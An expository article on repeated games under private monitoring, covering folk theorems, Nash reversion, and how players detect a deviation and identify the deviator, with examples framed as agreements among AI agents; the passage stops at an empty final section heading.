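# Identifying a deviator under private monitoring, and enforcing agreements among AI systems

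## Repeated games and the punishments that need a name

A repeated game models players who face the same decision with each other every round and can base their choices on what they learned in earlier rounds. Economists use it to study long relationships that no outside authority enforces, such as those between firms that collude on prices, buyers who deal with a supplier on trust, or villagers who insure one another. The players keep an agreement because anyone who breaks it gains now but loses later, when the others retaliate.

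The best-known results assume that everyone sees who broke the agreement. Under private monitoring, each player instead receives a separate, partial signal of what the others did. The players may know that something went wrong without knowing whom to punish, or they may suspect different players. Groups of AI agents that share a task often face this problem. How much such a group can enforce depends on which punishments require identifying the deviator, the player who departed from the agreed strategy.

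### The model

The game that the players repeat is the stage game. It consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Take three agents who each decide, every round, whether to pay 1 in order to give 0.6 to every agent, themselves included. An agent's payoff depends on its own choice and on how many of the other two contribute:

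| | Neither other contributes | One other contributes | Both others contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribute | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shirk | 0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

A player that contributes 1 gets back only 0.6 of it, so shirking yields 0.4 more whatever the others do. Shirking by everyone is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of the stage game, meaning the only combination of actions from which no player gains by changing alone. Everyone then gets 0, while full contribution would give everyone 0.8.

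Players value later rounds less than the present one. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on the next round relative to this one, so patient players have a δ close to 1. In *Lectures 5–6*, a set of MIT course notes, Wolitzky (2024) values a stream of payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃, … at (1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …). The factor 1 − δ turns the sum into a weighted average, so a payoff of 0.8 in every round is worth exactly 0.8.

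Two further notions mark out what an agreement could deliver. A list of payoffs, one per player, is feasible if the players can produce it by some mixture of action combinations, for instance by alternating between them. A player's minmax level is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when the player replies as well as possible. For player i it is

mᵢ = min (over the others' actions) max (over i's own action) of uᵢ.

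In the contribution game this level is 0, because the worst the other two can do is shirk, and the player's best reply is to shirk too. The usual definition lets the others randomise independently. If they can coordinate their random choices in secret, they may push the player's level lower. *General properties of long-run supergames* (Renault and Tomala, 2011) gives a three-player game in which such coordination lowers one player's level from 0 to −1/2.

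Monitoring is what the players learn between rounds. Under perfect monitoring, everyone sees every action. Under public monitoring, everyone sees the same signal, as when competing producers all see the market price but not one another's output. Private monitoring covers the remaining cases. Wolitzky's example is a group of firms that set prices in secret, each of which sees only its own sales. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, traces the difficulty of private monitoring to the lack of any information the players share.

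### The folk theorem and where the name enters

Folk theorems show, roughly, that patient players can sustain almost any outcome. They are called folk theorems because game theorists knew the basic one for years before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) starts from a version with perfect monitoring. In that version, if δ is high enough, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the minmax level are the payoffs of some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

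To prove this, let vᵢ be player i's payoff under the agreement, with vᵢ above mᵢ, and suppose that one fixed combination of actions yields these payoffs. (If none does, the players rotate among several or choose by a public lottery.) Everyone plays the agreed actions until some player j deviates alone. From the next round on, all the others permanently play the actions that hold j to mⱼ. If several players deviate at once, the rest ignore it, which is harmless because an equilibrium only has to deter players from deviating alone.

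Now compare the two courses open to player i. Keeping to the agreement is worth vᵢ. A deviation brings at most bᵢ, player i's best payoff anywhere in the stage game, for a single round, and at most mᵢ in each round afterwards. It does not pay if

vᵢ ≥ (1 − δ)bᵢ + δmᵢ, which is the same as δ ≥ (bᵢ − vᵢ)/(bᵢ − mᵢ).

Because vᵢ exceeds mᵢ, the fraction is below 1, so some discount factor satisfies the condition. Taking the largest of these fractions over all players completes the proof.

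The punishers need the deviator's name to switch to "the actions that hold j to mⱼ", because those actions generally differ from one j to another. Renault and Tomala index each punishing action by the player who carries it out and the player who suffers it, so a punisher can't look up the right action without knowing who the deviator is. The punishers must also agree on who j is. If one plays its part against player 3 while another plays its part against player 4, they may hold neither player down. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, therefore treat common knowledge of the deviator's identity among the other players as a precondition of such strategies, meaning that they all know it, know that the others know it, and so on.

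Players who see every action still cannot always tell whether someone has deviated. If an agreement requires a player to choose between two actions by tossing a fair coin, picking the more profitable one six times in a row could be luck. In *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026), players run a statistical test on each opponent's record and switch to permanent punishment once the test rejects honest play. One version of the test keeps the chance of ever punishing by mistake below a limit fixed in advance, but it deters only deviators who cheat in the same way every round. A second version examines the record block by block and deters every kind of deviation, but it does not guarantee that limit over the whole game.

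### Why the rewards depend on the name too

Minmax punishment forever may hurt the punishers more than the deviator, a problem the proof does not address. If so, they would rather not punish once the deviation has happened, and the threat should not deter anyone. Game theorists therefore require a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which following the strategy remains each player's best course after every possible history, including those in which someone has cheated.

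One repair is to punish reluctant punishers, then punish those who fail to punish them, and so on. This works without discounting, but Fudenberg and Maskin show by example that it can fail for any discount factor δ below 1. In their two-player game, the punisher loses 2 in every round of a punishment that holds the victim to 0. Only the threat of a longer punishment can make the punisher carry it out, and only a still longer one can enforce that longer punishment. Players discount distant rounds too heavily for the sequence to continue.

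Their own solution for three or more players uses rewards, and has three phases:

1. The players follow the agreement.
2. If player j deviates, the others hold j to the minmax level for a fixed number of rounds, long enough to wipe out the gain.
3. Afterwards the players move for good to a new set of payoffs, a little below the original agreement, in which everyone except j receives a bonus ε.

If any player k deviates during phase 2 or 3, phase 2 starts again with k as the target. This gives players a reason to punish even when punishing lowers their own payoff. A player who refuses gains a limited amount over a limited number of rounds but loses the bonus in every later round, and for a patient enough player the permanent loss is larger. The original deviator has no reason to resist either, since resisting only postpones the end of the punishment.

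The scheme thus uses the deviator's name twice, first to choose whom to hold down and then to choose who goes without the bonus. It needs a separate set of long-run payoffs for each possible deviator. *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games* (Abreu, Dutta and Smith, 1994), which also fixes a small gap in the 1986 construction, identifies the key requirement that each player do worse under their own set of payoffs than under anyone else's. Such payoffs exist whenever no two players rank all outcomes identically. When some players share the same ranking, the theorem can fail even under perfect monitoring. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example, three players each choose between two options, and all receive 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Each player's minmax level is 0, yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives them less than 1/4, because nobody can reward a punisher without rewarding the deviator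 by the same amount.

*A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) uses the same approach where players observe only their neighbours in a network. This requires a communication phase in which everyone learns the deviator's name and the round of the deviation. The bonus for punishing could tempt a player to invent a deviation by an innocent neighbour, so Benso designs the messages to guard against that.

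### Nash reversion

A much simpler punishment works in the contribution game. The agents contribute until somebody shirks, and then they all shirk forever, whoever shirked first. This is an example of Nash reversion, a permanent return by all players to an equilibrium of the stage game, which goes back to Friedman's *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (1971). An agent who keeps contributing gets 0.8 a round. One who shirks gets 1.2 once and 0 afterwards, a discounted average of 1.2(1 − δ) a round. An agent therefore gains nothing by shirking if 0.8 ≥ 1.2(1 − δ), or δ ≥ 1/3.

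This threat is credible without a bonus, because shirking is each agent's best reply when the others shirk. It also works without anyone knowing who deviated. A contributor who receives 0.2 instead of 0.8 can infer from its own payoff that exactly one of the others shirked, but not which one, and its next move is the same in either case.

The agents do have to agree that a deviation occurred, and when. If they need d rounds to notice and coordinate, and the shirker collects 1.2 in each of them, the condition becomes δᵈ ≥ 1/3. Increasing d from one round to five therefore raises the required discount factor from 0.33 to about 0.80. If they never agree, some go on contributing after others have stopped, and a lone contributor loses 0.4 a round. Communication can help players who see different signals agree. *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Sugaya, 2012)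 proves that threats of this kind suffice under private monitoring if players can use cheap talk (messages that don't directly affect payoffs and prove nothing by themselves) and a statistical condition holds on how each player's actions affect the signals.

Two-player games have a related punishment. After any deviation, both players hold each other to the minmax level for a while and then return to the agreement. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that this supports the whole folk theorem for two players. With three or more players it may be unavailable, since there may be no combination of actions that holds everyone to the minmax level at once. Many games lack such a combination, but the contribution game has one, general shirking, so its Nash reversion is already the harshest punishment possible.

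### What Nash reversion cannot do

Nash reversion cannot support an agreement that gives some player less than the stage-game equilibrium does, because that player would be better off under the punishment. Fudenberg and Maskin mention two firms that choose how much to produce. If one leads and the other accommodates it, the follower earns less than in the stage-game equilibrium, so a threat to return to that equilibrium gives the follower no reason to go along.

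A small change to the contribution game shows what knowing the deviator's name would add. Suppose each agent can also contribute nothing and give up 0.1 of its own payoff to reduce the payoff of one agent of its choice by 0.5. Nobody would do this in a single round, so general shirking remains the only stage-game equilibrium and Nash reversion still needs δ ≥ 1/3. But two agents who strike the same target every round can now hold its payoff to −1. This punishment is targeted, so the agents have to name someone to use it. By the formula in the proof above, the threat deters shirking once δ reaches 0.4/2.2, or about 0.18, if the agents believe it. Each strike loses the striker 0.1, so making the threat believable takes rewards and probably more patience.

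The other limitation of Nash reversion is that it also punishes the innocent agents. In the original game, a single act of shirking permanently reduces all three agents' payoffs from 0.8 to 0. Agents who know the culprit can do much better. They can require the culprit to contribute in every later round while the other two take turns shirking, and switch to general shirking only if someone breaks this arrangement too. The culprit then gets 0.2 a round and the others average about 0.7. No agent gains by breaking the arrangement if δ is at least 2/3. This requires more patience than Nash reversion, but the agents lose far less in total.

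The harm that the threat would do to bystanders matters mainly because noise can trigger the punishment even when nobody has deviated. Wolitzky considers two partners who earn 2 each when both work. A partner who shirks alone earns 3 and leaves the other with −1, and if both shirk they earn nothing. They see only a shared signal, which is good with probability p if both work and q if one shirks. A bad signal implicates both partners equally, and one will eventually occur even if both always work. If the partners always treat each other alike, each can earn at most 2 − (1 − p)/(p − q). With p = 0.9 and q = 0.6 that is about 1.67, and greater patience does not raise it. Now suppose each partner has a separate signal, good with probability p after work and q after shirking, and a partner with a bad signal pays the other 1/(p − q). The payments cancel out on average and a partner gains nothing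 by shirking, so sufficiently patient partners can earn the full 2 because they know whose signal was bad.

*A Folk Theorem under Anonymity* (Yoon, 1999) covers an important exception, games in which the players are interchangeable and everyone sees which actions were played but not who played them. Each player still knows whether a deviation occurred and whether they committed it themselves. The punishers can therefore all play the same action whoever the deviator is, and the deviator, who knows their own part, plays it because deviating again would restart the punishment. Yoon proves a full folk theorem on this basis. The original contribution game qualifies if the agents see how many contributed. Yoon presents the scheme as punishing the deviator alone, which is slightly generous, since everyone ends up somewhat worse off than under the original agreement, with the deviator worst off.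 The scheme also requires that players be interchangeable and that each of them detect every deviation without error. When a sanction has to be aimed at a particular player, as in the version of the game with strikes, the players again need the deviator's name.

Renault and Tomala list the main obstacles to carrying the folk theorem beyond perfect monitoring. Three of them concern what the players know about a deviation:

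- Nobody else sees it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player relative of the contribution game, players who learn nothing about each other's actions can sustain only mutual defection, however patient they are.
- Some players see it and others do not, as when each observes only the neighbours in a network. The witnesses then have to inform the rest, who need a reason to believe them.
- Everyone sees that somebody deviated, but only the deviator knows who. Nash reversion remains available. Outside symmetric games like Yoon's, minmax play against the culprit generally does not, and neither do the bonuses that make it credible.

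## Detecting a deviation and identifying the deviator

Players can punish a deviation only if they detect it, that is, learn that somebody has departed from the agreement. To target the punishment, they also need attribution, which means learning who deviated. Without attribution, even a simple punishment such as Nash reversion substantially lowers the players' payoffs when signals are noisy.

### Deviations that leave no trace

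No threat can deter a deviation that nobody will ever notice, so an agreement must not leave any player with a profitable one. It is tempting to count a deviation as undetectable whenever the other players' signals stay the same. Renault and Tomala, following work that Ehud Lehrer published between 1989 and 1992, add a further clause. If signals contain no noise, a switch from the agreed action a to another action b is undetectable when

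1. every other player receives the same signal after b as after a, whatever the rest play, and
2. the player who chooses b can still work out the signal that a would have brought.

If a player is alone in a closed room and can neither see the other players nor be seen by them, every deviation by that player meets both clauses. An agreement can therefore require only that the player make a best reply to what the others are expected to do.

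The second clause matters because somebody may later ask the player what they saw. Renault and Tomala show this with a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. Player 1 never sees anything. Player 2 sees player 1's action only when player 2 cooperates. If player 2 defects, player 1 notices nothing, so the deviation meets the first clause, but it fails the second because player 2 no longer knows what player 1 did.

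A mediator, a neutral party that collects reports and privately recommends actions, can make use of that gap:

- In every round the mediator recommends cooperation to player 2. It usually recommends cooperation to player 1 too, but in round t it recommends defection with probability 1/√t.
- Player 2 then reports what player 1 did.
- If the report ever differs from the recommendation, the mediator recommends defection to both players for good.

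Player 2's report immediately reveals any deviation by player 1. Player 2 can defect, but then has to guess what to report. Over 10,000 rounds, each guess is wrong with a probability of at least 1/100, so the chance that 1,000 defections go undetected is below 0.00005. Even those 1,000 would raise player 2's average payoff by only about 0.1. Over longer stretches, the possible gain shrinks towards zero, as does the share of rounds in which player 1 defects on instruction, which is about 2% of the first 10,000. Both players' long-run average payoffs therefore approach 3. Renault and Tomala find that without the mediator, the two can sustain only mutual defection.

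For two players with a mediator, undetectable deviations are the only new obstacle. The players can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each at least their minmax level and leave neither with a profitable undetectable deviation. They don't need to identify the deviator, because two players can hold each other to their minmax levels at the same time. With three or more players, a deviation may put several under suspicion, so the payoffs must also satisfy a condition on groups of suspects, which Renault and Tomala call joint rationality.

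### Two conditions on noisy signals

Most signals are noisy, meaning that a deviation changes only how likely each one is, so a single signal rarely proves anything. If two kinds of behaviour give each signal the same probability, players cannot tell them apart, however long they collect signals and whatever statistical test they run.

The standard result for signals that everyone sees comes from *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994). It rests on two conditions, which *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2016) states in terms of matrices. With the other players' behavior held fixed, the matrix Aᵢ has one row for each action of player i and one column for each possible signal. Each entry is the probability of that signal after that action.

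**Individual full rank** holds for player i if the rows of Aᵢ are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others. Player i then cannot change behaviour, even by randomising, without changing the probabilities of the signals, so any deviation is statistically detectable.

**Pairwise full rank** holds for players i and j if the matrix made by placing Aᵢ on top of Aⱼ has rank

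(number of i's actions) + (number of j's actions) − 1.

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. The formula subtracts 1 because both halves describe the same signals when i and j both do as agreed, so one overlap is unavoidable. If there is no other, nothing that i can do instead has the same effect on the signals as anything that j can do instead. This condition concerns attribution. (Similar conditions apply to players' reports when monitoring is private.)

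Individual full rank needs at least as many possible signals as the player has actions. Levin (2006) considers this a strong requirement in *Repeated Games II*. Pairwise full rank needs more signals, at least three for two players with two actions each.

### A team that cannot tell its workers apart

Consider a team of two workers who can each work or shirk. Both see the team's output but not each other's effort. Output is bad with probability 0.1 if both work and 0.5 if either of them shirks. Starting from an agreement that both work, the stacked matrix is:

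| | Bad output | Good output |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 works | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Worker 1 shirks | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Worker 2 works | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Worker 2 shirks | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two rows for each worker are linearly independent, so individual full rank holds, and a long enough run of output will expose constant shirking. But pairwise full rank fails, because it requires rank 3 and the four rows together have rank 2. The record contains no evidence about which worker shirked.

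Even if one worker's shirking did more damage than the other's, that difference would not be enough to identify who shirked. Suppose worker 2's shirking raised the chance of bad output to 0.8. Worker 2 could then shirk in four rounds out of seven, chosen at random, and bad output would be as frequent as if worker 1 always shirked. With only two possible outputs, one worker can always imitate the other in this way.

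The workers can still deter shirking by punishing both of them after bad output. To find the cost, let g be what a worker gains by shirking for one round, and let p and q be the chances of bad output without and with shirking. (In Wolitzky's partnership game these letters stood for the chances of a good signal.) Suppose that bad output triggers a punishment that costs each worker L in future payoffs, valued from the present round. Shirking brings g at once and raises the chance of the punishment by q − p, so it does not pay if

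(q − p)L ≥ g, which is the same as L ≥ g/(q − p).

Now suppose that the threat works and nobody shirks. Output is still bad with probability p, and the workers must then carry out the punishment, or the threat would be empty. Even the mildest punishment that deters shirking costs each worker, in an average round,

pL = g·p/(q − p).

In the team, L has to be 2.5g, and workers who have done nothing wrong bear all of the average loss of g/4 per worker.

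The discount factor δ does not appear in the formula. More patient workers fear a given punishment more, so they can use it less often, but they also lose more when it happens. In Wolitzky's example, two partners each earn 2 by working, and either can gain 1 by shirking. With the team's probabilities, the most they can earn if they treat each other alike is 1.75 each. To achieve this, they hold a public lottery after every bad output to decide whether to stop working for good. When δ is 0.9, the chance of stopping has to be 16%. When δ is 0.99, it can fall to 1.4%, but stopping then destroys eleven times as much future payoff. When δ is below about 0.59, even stopping after every bad output does not deter shirking.

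If partners stop cooperating for good after the first bad output, their average payoff falls as they become more patient. They average 1.05 a round when the discount factor δ is 0.9, but only 0.18 when δ is 0.99. The first bad output comes after ten rounds on average, and more patient partners give more weight to the rounds after it, when cooperation has ended.

Better information reduces the loss. If the chance of bad output were 1% without shirking and still 50% with it, the loss would be only about 0.02g. If shirking raised the chance only from 10% to 15%, the loss would be 2g, which is all that Wolitzky's partners gain by cooperating.

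The timing of information also matters. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, separate the effects of patience, shorter rounds and faster reporting, which are equivalent under perfect monitoring. The loss of g/4 assumes that the workers see each output before the next round starts. Suppose instead that they learn two outputs together and punish only if both are bad. This happens with probability 0.01 if nobody shirks and 0.05 if one worker shirks once, so the punishment has to lower a worker's payoff by 25g to deter shirking. Leaving aside discounting between the two rounds, the average loss falls to g/8 a round. A punishment this large is possible only if the workers are patient enough. They must also not learn the first output early, since a worker who knew it was good could safely shirk in the second round.

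### Moving payoff from the suspect to the others

Punishing one worker need not reduce the team's total payoff if the other worker receives what the first one loses. This does not work when there is only one kind of bad output, because a payment from worker 1 to worker 2 after bad output would deter worker 1 but give worker 2 a reason to cause it. Each worker has to lose 2.5g after bad output, so neither can receive what the other loses.

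Now suppose that bad output is either late, which is more often worker 1's doing, or faulty, which is more often worker 2's.

| | Good | Late | Faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Only worker 1 shirks | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Only worker 2 shirks | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The total chance of bad output is the same as before, but the three rows are linearly independent, so pairwise full rank holds. Suppose worker 1 pays worker 2 an amount x whenever output is late, and worker 2 pays worker 1 x whenever it is faulty. If both work, the payments cancel out on average. If only one worker shirks, that worker expects to pay 0.4x and receive 0.1x, a net loss of 0.3x. A payment of g/0.3, or about 3.3g, therefore deters both workers from shirking, and the money stays within the team.

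Attribution in this sense is much weaker than proof. In equilibrium nobody shirks, so the workers know that anyone who is penalized is innocent. The scheme works because the signal points to one worker more than to the other, and the errors even out over time.

Naghizadeh and Liu apply the idea to firms that agree to share information about their security failures. Each firm would rather conceal its failures because disclosure is costly. An outside monitor publishes a fallible verdict on every firm. In their two-firm example, future payoffs stay the same when the monitor clears both firms. When it flags only one, that firm's future payoff falls and the other's rises. If the scheme gives the firms equal weight, the fall equals the rise, and payoffs also stay the same when both are flagged. If the monitor flags 10% of honest firms and 60% of concealing ones, for example, the shift would have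 to be twice the cost of disclosure to deter concealment.

Players who cannot pay each other money can instead shift future play in one player's favour, but this is less efficient. When one of Wolitzky's partners works while the other shirks, the first loses 3 compared with joint work and the second gains only 1. Patience solves this problem, although it did not help the team with one kind of bad output. A payment of x today is worth about (1 − δ)x a round when spread over the whole future, so very patient players need only tiny shifts in their average payoffs. The possible pairs of average payoffs form an area on a graph, and a smooth curve can be drawn just inside its edge. A tiny step along this curve is almost a straight exchange of one player's payoff for the other's. The shortfall from a straight exchange grows with the square of the step, so it shrinks faster than the step as δ approaches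 1.

This is the idea behind the 1994 folk theorem. In the form that Naghizadeh and Liu give, it assumes that

- the set of feasible payoffs has full dimension, so that the players can raise or lower each one's payoff separately,
- pairwise full rank holds for every pair of players at the combinations of actions that produce the extreme feasible payoffs, and
- individual full rank holds for each player when the others hold that player to the minmax level, and the minmax payoffs are inefficient.

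Sufficiently patient players can then sustain any payoffs strictly inside the set that gives everyone more than the minmax level, using strategies that depend only on the public signals. This excludes perfect efficiency. As Levin explains, players can average an extreme payoff only if every round yields that payoff. The future would then have to be equally good after every signal, so nobody would have a reason to resist a short-term gain. Money removes this limit, as it did for Wolitzky's partners.

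Identifying the deviator remains useful even when the only threat is a return to a stage-game equilibrium. *Fudenberg Levine and Maskin* (2010), a set of notes on the theorem, describes a version for such threats that covers all payoffs better for everyone than the stage-game equilibrium. That version still assumes that signals can distinguish the deviations of any two players. Players can carry out the threat without knowing who deviated, but then they have to do so too often.

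### Price wars and partnerships

Green and Porter's 1984 model of a cartel is the classic case of punishing everyone for a bad signal. Firms secretly choose how much to produce, and all of them see the market price. MIT OpenCourseWare's *6.254 : Game Theory with Engineering Applications* notes that a low price could come from high output or from low demand. In the strategy Levin describes, the firms restrict output until the price falls below a set trigger. They then produce the higher quantities of the stage-game equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds before restricting output again.

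A lower trigger means fewer price wars but more temptation to cheat, while longer wars reduce the temptation but destroy more profit. Whatever trigger and length the firms choose, they cannot earn the full monopoly profit. In equilibrium no firm cheats, so low demand starts every price war. These wars help hold the cartel together, though an outsider might mistake one for the cartel's collapse.

The cartel has a better chance than the team of identifying a deviator from its signal. Levin credits Fudenberg and colleagues with showing that the inefficiency comes from restricting the firms to symmetric strategies. Suppose that two firms can each produce 4, 5 or 6 units. If both are supposed to produce 5, a deviation by either firm leads to a total of 9 or 11, so the price doesn't show which firm deviated. If firm 1 is supposed to produce 4 and firm 2 to produce 6, firm 1 can only raise the total,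 to 11 or 12, and firm 2 can only lower it, to 8 or 9. With enough different prices, pairwise full rank can then hold, and the firms can take turns producing the larger share. Randomising can help in a similar way. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (2025) points out that mixed actions enlarge the set of deviations that players can detect.

No such rearrangement helps the partners studied by Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986), in *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting*. Two partners choose how much effort to put into a venture that either succeeds or fails. The chance of success is the sum of their efforts, up to a maximum of 1. Each gets 1 after a success, and an effort of a costs the partner who makes it a constant times a². When that constant is 2.8, the payoffs per partner are:

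| | Effort by each partner | Average payoff to each |
|---|---|---|
| Stage-game equilibrium | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Best equilibrium of the repeated game | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Efficient cooperation | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Radner and colleagues prove that the partners' average equilibrium payoff cannot exceed 0.30 for any discount factor below 1. Each partner chooses from a continuum of effort levels, but there are only two outcomes, so slacking by either partner has the same effect on what they see.

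The two players reach 0.30 by each putting in an effort of 0.5, which makes success certain, and threatening to go back to the stage-game equilibrium for good after the first failure. Since failure never happens by accident, they never have to carry out the threat. But they have to work harder than is efficient, because at the efficient level the venture would fail 29% of the time without anyone slacking, so a failure wouldn't prove that someone had slacked.

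In this game, players who do not discount at all can do better and reach full efficiency. The discounted game therefore does not approach the undiscounted one as players become more patient. This is a reason for caution about results stated only for long-run averages, including Renault and Tomala's.

Radner and colleagues trace the loss to rewards. A player whose effort nobody sees must do better than average after a success, to balance the punishment after a failure. If neither partner can see the other's effort, both need this reward after the same success. To leave room for both rewards, the agreed payoffs must stay below the efficient level by an amount that does not shrink as the partners become more patient. When an employer's conduct is visible and an employee's effort is not, only the employee needs the reward. The employer can pay for it after a success and recover the money after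 a failure, and almost nothing is lost if both are patient enough.

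## When the deviator's name is common knowledge

The workers in the team never had proof of who shirked, but in other settings some players see a deviation clearly. Each of them may know whom to punish without knowing whether the others know it too, in which case the deviator's name is not common knowledge. Berwanger and Ramanujam require common knowledge of the name for targeted punishment. Some punishments do need that, but many work with less.

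### Knowledge as what a player can rule out

Berwanger and Ramanujam define knowledge in terms of histories, which are complete records of play up to some round. Two histories are indistinguishable to a player who makes the same observations in both. A player has private knowledge of an event if it occurred in every history that the player cannot distinguish from the actual one. This kind of knowledge depends only on the player's information, not on whether the player has drawn the conclusion. In *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, Moses (2016) remarks that even a lamp's switch, when off, "knows" that the lamp is dark.

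Common knowledge extends this to chains of histories. A chain starts at the actual history, and each step leads to a history that some member of the group cannot distinguish from the previous one. An event is common knowledge in the group if it occurred in every history that a chain of any finite length can reach.

Player i has deviated if the history departs from the agreed play and only player i's action differs at the first departure. Once the others have common knowledge that player i has deviated, they keep that knowledge, because nothing that happens later can undo the deviation.

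Everyone can know the deviator's name without it being common knowledge. For example, three agents draw on a shared store, and agent 3 has agreed to take no more than a quota. Agent 1 can check whether agent 3 exceeded the quota, but not by how much. Agent 2 watches the store and notices a shortfall only if it is large.

| Agent 3 takes | Agent 1 observes | Agent 2 observes |
|---|---|---|
| Its quota | Within quota | Nothing unusual |
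| A little more | Over quota | Nothing unusual |
| Much more | Over quota | Shortfall |

Suppose agent 3 takes much more than its quota. Agents 1 and 2 both know that agent 3 broke the agreement, but agent 1 cannot rule out that agent 3 took only a little more. In that case, agent 2 would have noticed nothing and could not have ruled out that agent 3 kept to its quota. The chain reaches an innocent history in two steps, so agent 1 does not know that agent 2 knows agent 3 broke the agreement.

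A larger deviation does not necessarily make the deviator's name common knowledge. Suppose agent 1 cannot tell an excess of 1 unit from 2, or 3 from 4, and so on, while agent 2 cannot tell 0 from 1, or 2 from 3, and so on. If agent 3 takes 100 units too many, agent 1 thinks the excess might be 99. If it were 99, agent 2 would think it might be 98, and this chain continues down to 0. Everyone knows that everyone knows, up to 99 levels, that agent 3 deviated, but the name is still not common knowledge because the chain reaches 0.

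Players can use later rounds to close the gap. Berwanger and Ramanujam call a set of strategies, one for each player, a deviator-detection strategy if it meets two conditions:

- If everyone follows it, the play belongs to a target set fixed in advance.
- If any one player departs from it in any way, all the others eventually have common knowledge that this player deviated.

In the quota example, agents 1 and 2 could simultaneously announce in the next round what they observed. If at most one agent ever deviates, a large excess then becomes common knowledge, because agent 3 is the only deviator and so both announcements must be true. A small excess does not become common knowledge, because agent 2 noticed nothing and cannot tell an honest announcement by agent 1 from a false one.

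### Why punishers might need common knowledge

The argument that punishers need common knowledge of the deviator's name rests on three claims about targeted punishment. The punishment fails unless the punishers start at the same time. They must all take part and target the same player. A player who starts alone looks like a deviator to anyone who does not know the reason, and so risks being punished too.

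A principle that Moses calls the knowledge of preconditions links these claims to common knowledge. If an agent may act only when some fact is true, it may act only when it knows that the fact is true. In one of Moses's examples, a legal system that jails only the guilty needs judges who know that the defendant is guilty. To prove the principle, suppose an agent acts without knowing the fact. Then there is another possible situation in which the agent has the same information but the fact is false. Since the agent's action depends only on its information, it would act there too and break the rule.

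Now suppose that agents 1 and 2 are the punishers and may strike agent 3 only if it has deviated. Agent 1 must then know that agent 3 deviated before it strikes. If each punisher strikes only when the other does, agent 1's knowledge is a precondition of agent 2's strike, so agent 2 must know that agent 1 knows. Agent 1 must in turn know that agent 2 knows this, and so on without end. Moses proves that, in a group of any size, when actions can only happen together, every precondition of any one of them must be common knowledge before anyone acts.

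No protocol can get around this theorem, but the theorem assumes that the punishers never act separately and never punish an innocent player. Whether a punishment needs common knowledge therefore depends on how much harm relaxing those requirements would do.

### Punishers who start at different times

In the contribution game with strikes, each striker reduces the target's payoff by 0.5, whether or not the other agent also strikes. Suppose agent 3 shirks, agent 1 sees it at once, and agent 2 learns of it one round later. Each agent keeps contributing until it starts to strike. The table shows how patient agent 3 must be for each response to deter it.

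| Response | Agent 3's payoffs, starting with the deviation | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Both strike from the next round, as if both had seen it | 1.2, −1, −1, −1, … | 0.18 |
| Agent 1 strikes from the next round, agent 2 joins a round later | 1.2, 0.1, −1, −1, … | 0.28 |
| Agent 1 strikes and agent 2 never joins | 1.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, … | 0.36 |
| Agent 1 waits so that both can start together | 1.2, 1.2, −1, −1, … | 0.43 |

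Here it is a mistake to insist on a simultaneous start. Waiting one round for agent 2 makes for a weaker threat than striking alone forever. (These figures leave aside the rewards that the strikers need.)

Punishers learning the deviator's name at the same time matters more when the punishment depends on their combination of actions. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) describes a game with players numbered 0 to 4. Players 2, 3 and 4 get 1 each under the agreement. Any of them can divert play to a state that gives all three 2 if play keeps returning there. Everyone sees the diversion, but not everyone sees who caused it. Players 0 and 1 can punish by choosing a pair of actions. One pair leaves player 2 with nothing, another leaves player 3 with nothing, and a third leaves player 4 with nothing. If only one punisher knows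 who deviated, the pair may punish the wrong player.

Whether the punishers can learn the name depends on who observes whom. In one version, player 0 sees player 4's actions and player 4 sees player 3's. A deviation by player 4 or player 3 therefore leads to a report, which player 0 passes on to player 1. No one sees player 2, but if enough rounds pass without a report, players 0 and 1 can conclude that player 2 deviated. A Nash equilibrium then supports the agreement. In another version, only player 4's deviations lead to a report, so the punishers cannot tell whether player 2 or player 3 deviated, and no Nash equilibrium supports the agreement.

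Bouyer and Thomasset also prove that players who can send messages to their neighbours can sustain any Nash equilibrium payoff with a simple rule, under which anyone who sees the deviator sends out the name and everyone else passes it on. Players may learn the name at different times, and some may never learn it. An equilibrium requires only that the deviator does not gain. This counts against treating common knowledge as a general precondition, though a Nash equilibrium does not guarantee that the punishers would want to punish. Bouyer's *Games on graphs with a public signal monitoring* (2017) draws the same contrast with work on deviator detection, noting that players can sometimes punish the relevant suspects without common knowledge of who deviated.

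Some punishments have to start in a fixed order, for instance when agent 2 may act only after agent 1 has. Moses shows that this requires only finitely many levels of knowledge. The second punisher must know that the first knew of the deviation, the third must know that the second knew this, and so on up to the last punisher.

A player who punishes alone looks like a deviator only if the strategy treats an unexplained strike as a deviation. The strategy could instead call for the other players to join in, so that they learn from the strike who deviated. But an agent could then attack an innocent rival and pass the attack off as punishment, so players who rely on such signals need some way to check them.

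### Lost messages and missing clocks

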